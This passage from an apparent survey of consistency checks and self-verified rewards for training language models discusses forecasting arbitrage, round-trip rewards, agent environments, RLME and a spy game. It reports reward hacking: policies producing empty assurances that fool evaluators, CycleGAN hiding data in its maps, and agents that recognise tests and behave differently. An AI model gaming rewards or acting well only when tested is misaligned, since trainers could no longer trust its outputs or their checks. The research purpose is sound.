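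Leela broke this rule by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from real games. On boards without pawns, rotating the board should not change the evaluation either, but Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 generated positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. These failures are proven errors in a superhuman system, but a program that rated every position 0 would have no such failures.

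In the legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. Making a suspect's criminal record worse must not turn a refusal into an approval, but it did in 78 cases. Fluri and colleagues note that the model may have been fairly consistent because each case had only a few features, which makes a simple rule easy to apply. A simple rule can be consistent and still unjust, such as refusing bail to everyone, which never breaks the relation.

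The forecasting test used questions about events years away. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, but GPT-4 missed this by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions. On a harder relation between conditional probabilities, its violations exceeded 0.2 in 58.8% of cases, though that measure is scaled differently. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Large violations on opposites fell to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. This matters for training because a trainer can reward only a limited number of relations, and here better consistency on one did not improve consistency on the rest.

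### Inconsistent forecasts as a betting profit

Later work puts all such violations on one scale by treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned a stock a 40% chance of a small fall the next day, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The last figure should be the sum of the first two, 78.33%. Someone who buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets and sells the same amount of the combined bet pays 0.2611 and receives 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, which leaves a certain profit of about 0.011.

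In general, let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $E_i$ and $b_i$ the stake on it, with negative stakes for bets against. The arbitrage profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \leq 1}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\big(\mathbf{1}[\omega \in E_i] - p_i\big),$$

the largest profit that a bettor with a total stake of 1 can guarantee across all possible outcomes $\omega$. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, it is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the forecasts. The calculation therefore covers every relation that probability theory imposes on the chosen events, and it needs no outcomes.

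Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier used a related measure with a market whose prices respond to trades. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Forecasts of 50% and 60% yield about 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% yield about 0.06, although each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%. The larger value makes sense because 89% implies 11% for the other forecast, which is eleven times the 1% given.

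#### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasts are useful for research because researchers can measure the model's accuracy once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on eight language models and found that the more consistent ones were generally more accurate, though the strength of the link depended on the relation. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities, $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$, had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Averaged over all ten relations, the arbitrage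 measure had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, not much above the 0.55 and 0.38 for errors on a general-knowledge exam. Much of the link may therefore exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models on stock returns. Arbitrage profit differed by a factor of about 100 between the best and worst models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Consistency also depended on the prompt, where irrelevant details could increase arbitrage profit tenfold.

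#### Whether enforcing consistency makes forecasts more accurate

There is a mathematical reason to expect a small benefit. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate, but it improves the second by more, so the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. For relations such as ordering and adding up to 1, this correction never increases the total squared error, because the consistent forecasts form a convex set that contains the true probabilities, and moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes you further from any point in it. However,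 the improvement may be tiny, and it may be on a question that nobody cares about.

Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the consistent ones that a bettor would use against it. This made the forecasts more consistent on the relation used to make the replacements, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other relations.

Yuan and colleagues got further. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, added logically related questions written by another model, and compared several ways of reconciling the answers on 1,587 test questions:

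| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about adding up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| An untrained language model reconciles them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| A language model trained to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model learned from both actual outcomes and a penalty for inconsistency, and its input included the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement shrank to 2.7%, about the same as that of the purely mathematical correction. Averaging ten forecasts also did better than enforcing consistency alone.

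Training on outcomes can improve consistency even when consistency isn't rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced arbitrage violations by 15%, although forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent. Rewarding consistency alone can favor useless forecasts. A policy that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on paraphrases and opposites, and one that predicts a single absurd future with certainty passes every check. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using arbitrage profit as a training penalty, but only alongside other signals, because a perfectly coherent model can still have terrible beliefs.

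### Round trips

Some tasks can be reversed. If a policy translates a text from English to German and a second model translates it back, the result should mean the same as the original. If the policy describes a picture and an image generator draws the description, the new picture should resemble the original. Comparing the result with the original gives a reward without a reference translation or caption.

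A round-trip translation check catches a translation that leaves out a sentence, since the second model cannot restore it. It misses errors that the second model reverses when translating back into English. For example, a policy might translate the "bank" of a river as "Bank", which in German is a bench or a financial institution, and the second model might turn it back into "bank". A policy can also get the best round-trip score by returning the English text unchanged.

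In 2016, Di He and colleagues trained translation models on round trips and also rewarded fluent text in the target language, which rules out copying the source sentence. Their French-to-English system started from a tenth of the usual translated sentence pairs and performed about as well as one trained on all of them. In 2025, Hyojin Bahng and colleagues ranked captions by how closely a picture generated from each matched the original, and ranked generated pictures by how well their captions recovered the prompt. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, and it beat existing measures at judging detailed captions. He's team combined the round trip with a fluency reward, and Bahng's team used it to train a separate reward model, so neither result shows what happens when a policy optimizes the round trip alone for a long time.

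A reward for recovering the input can teach a system to hide information in its output. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, was trained this way to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. In 2017, Casey Chu and colleagues noticed that the recovered photographs contained roof details that were not visible in the maps. The system had hidden them in the maps as a pattern too faint to see. Its two halves could develop this hidden signal because they trained together. Freezing the model that reverses the translation makes this much harder, but the policy can still learn what that model preserves, such as words left in the original language when the task is translating text.

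### Tasks that change the world

When an agent writes a script, the verifier can test a relation by running the script again on new data. Many agents instead book, buy, send or edit things, so testing a relation means running the whole agent again from the same starting point.

Without a reset, the first run affects the second. If the agent buys the last cheap seat in the first run, it will find a higher price in the second, and a correct agent will violate the rule that a later deadline must not raise the price. No one can take back the emails it sent, either. Trainers of agents that operate computers already build resettable environments for ordinary rewards. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires each training task to have a fixed initial state, a finished state that the task's generator can reach, and a verifier that rejects the initial state and accepts the finished one. An environment like this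 could also run a follow-up task, which a live website usually could not.

Randomness can also make an agent appear to violate a relation. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing both the original task and the follow-up, one run succeeds and the other fails in 32% of pairs, even though the agent treats both versions equally well. Eniser and colleagues therefore ran the policy 50 times from each state. With 50 runs, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for a success rate of 80% and 8 points for the difference between two such rates, so only large differences stand out. Running 50 trials is practical for a simple game, but usually not for an agent that works for an hour per run.

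Another test needs fewer runs because it fixes the simulator's random numbers and compares single runs. Most of the faults it found were genuine (98% in the lander game), but in the driving game it found only 71, compared with 553 for the test that used repeated runs. Fixing the random numbers is harder when the environment includes other people or outside services.

The agent may also recognize the follow-up as a test, for example because a table's columns have names like "col_17" or because the request is identical to an earlier one except for the deadline. If it keeps notes between runs, it could look up its first answer and repeat it, which satisfies any invariance relation. It could also learn to be careful only when it sees signs of a test. The trainer can reduce these risks by starting each run without memory and by altering both versions, for example by giving the columns random names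 in every run so that neither table looks like the original.

### Essays and research judgments

Two good essays on the same question may share no sentences, and a small change in the question can justify a different essay. A difference between two outputs therefore doesn't prove that either one is wrong.

The relations that do hold are narrow. If a report's growth figure changes from 3% to 30%, a summary that quotes the figure must change too. This check catches a summary written from memory, but it misses one that quotes the right figure and misrepresents the report's argument. Similarly, a research adviser must not rate a proposed experiment as less worth running when it becomes cheaper and nothing else changes. This check catches an adviser who switches between approval and rejection for no reason, but it misses one who recommends every experiment.

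A relation about quality would need a change that predictably affects quality. For example, deleting an essay's central argument should make the essay worse, but removing an argument improves some essays. Anyone who could reliably predict these effects could probably judge the essays directly.

#### Asking a model about the output

One substitute is to ask a language model a general question about each output. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) presents one version, RLME. It gives an evaluator the problem, the policy's response, and a question such as "Is the answer correct?". The reward is the log probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". The evaluator can be the policy itself.

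On school mathematics, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four models did not prevent the collapse, since the policy found phrases that most of them accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also found that a policy that judges itself becomes too lenient unless the trainer explicitly guards against it.

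For essays, nobody has a true answer to show the evaluator. But Rentschler and Roberts got useful results from a narrower question, whether an answer follows from a given text. When they added this check to a reward based on known answers, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test of faithfulness to surprising texts, but fell from 62.1% to 57.0% on the kinds of questions used in training.

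#### Games with a known outcome

The other substitute turns the task into a game that poses a different question, one with a known answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a game for summaries and stories. Several players each summarize the same document, but one, the spy, gets a version with a fifth of the text hidden. All the players then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is. They earn reward for voting correctly, and as writers they lose reward when others suspect them.

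This resembles the planning rule that an easier version of a problem must not get a worse result, since a writer with the whole document should be able to produce a better summary than one with most of it. Unlike RLME's evaluator, the voters are trained against a fact, so they gain nothing by approving of empty assurances. But that fact is only about who saw the full document, and writers still earn their reward from votes.

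Ten doctoral students compared stories by a 4-billion-parameter model before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's stories for 80% of prompts in one collection and 85% in another. The trained model was about even with a model rewarded by GPT-4o's rubric scores, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained on its scores. In 100 story games and 100 summary games, players who received more votes against them tended to have written worse texts, according to GPT-4o's ranking.

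The game rewards a summary for showing that its writer read everything, which is only part of what makes a summary good. Writers with the full text could reveal the spy by quoting a word from every paragraph, much as CycleGAN hid photographs in its maps. Wang and colleagues do not report this, but a longer run might produce it. The choice of game also matters, since training on the mathematical version made a model worse at both summaries and stories.
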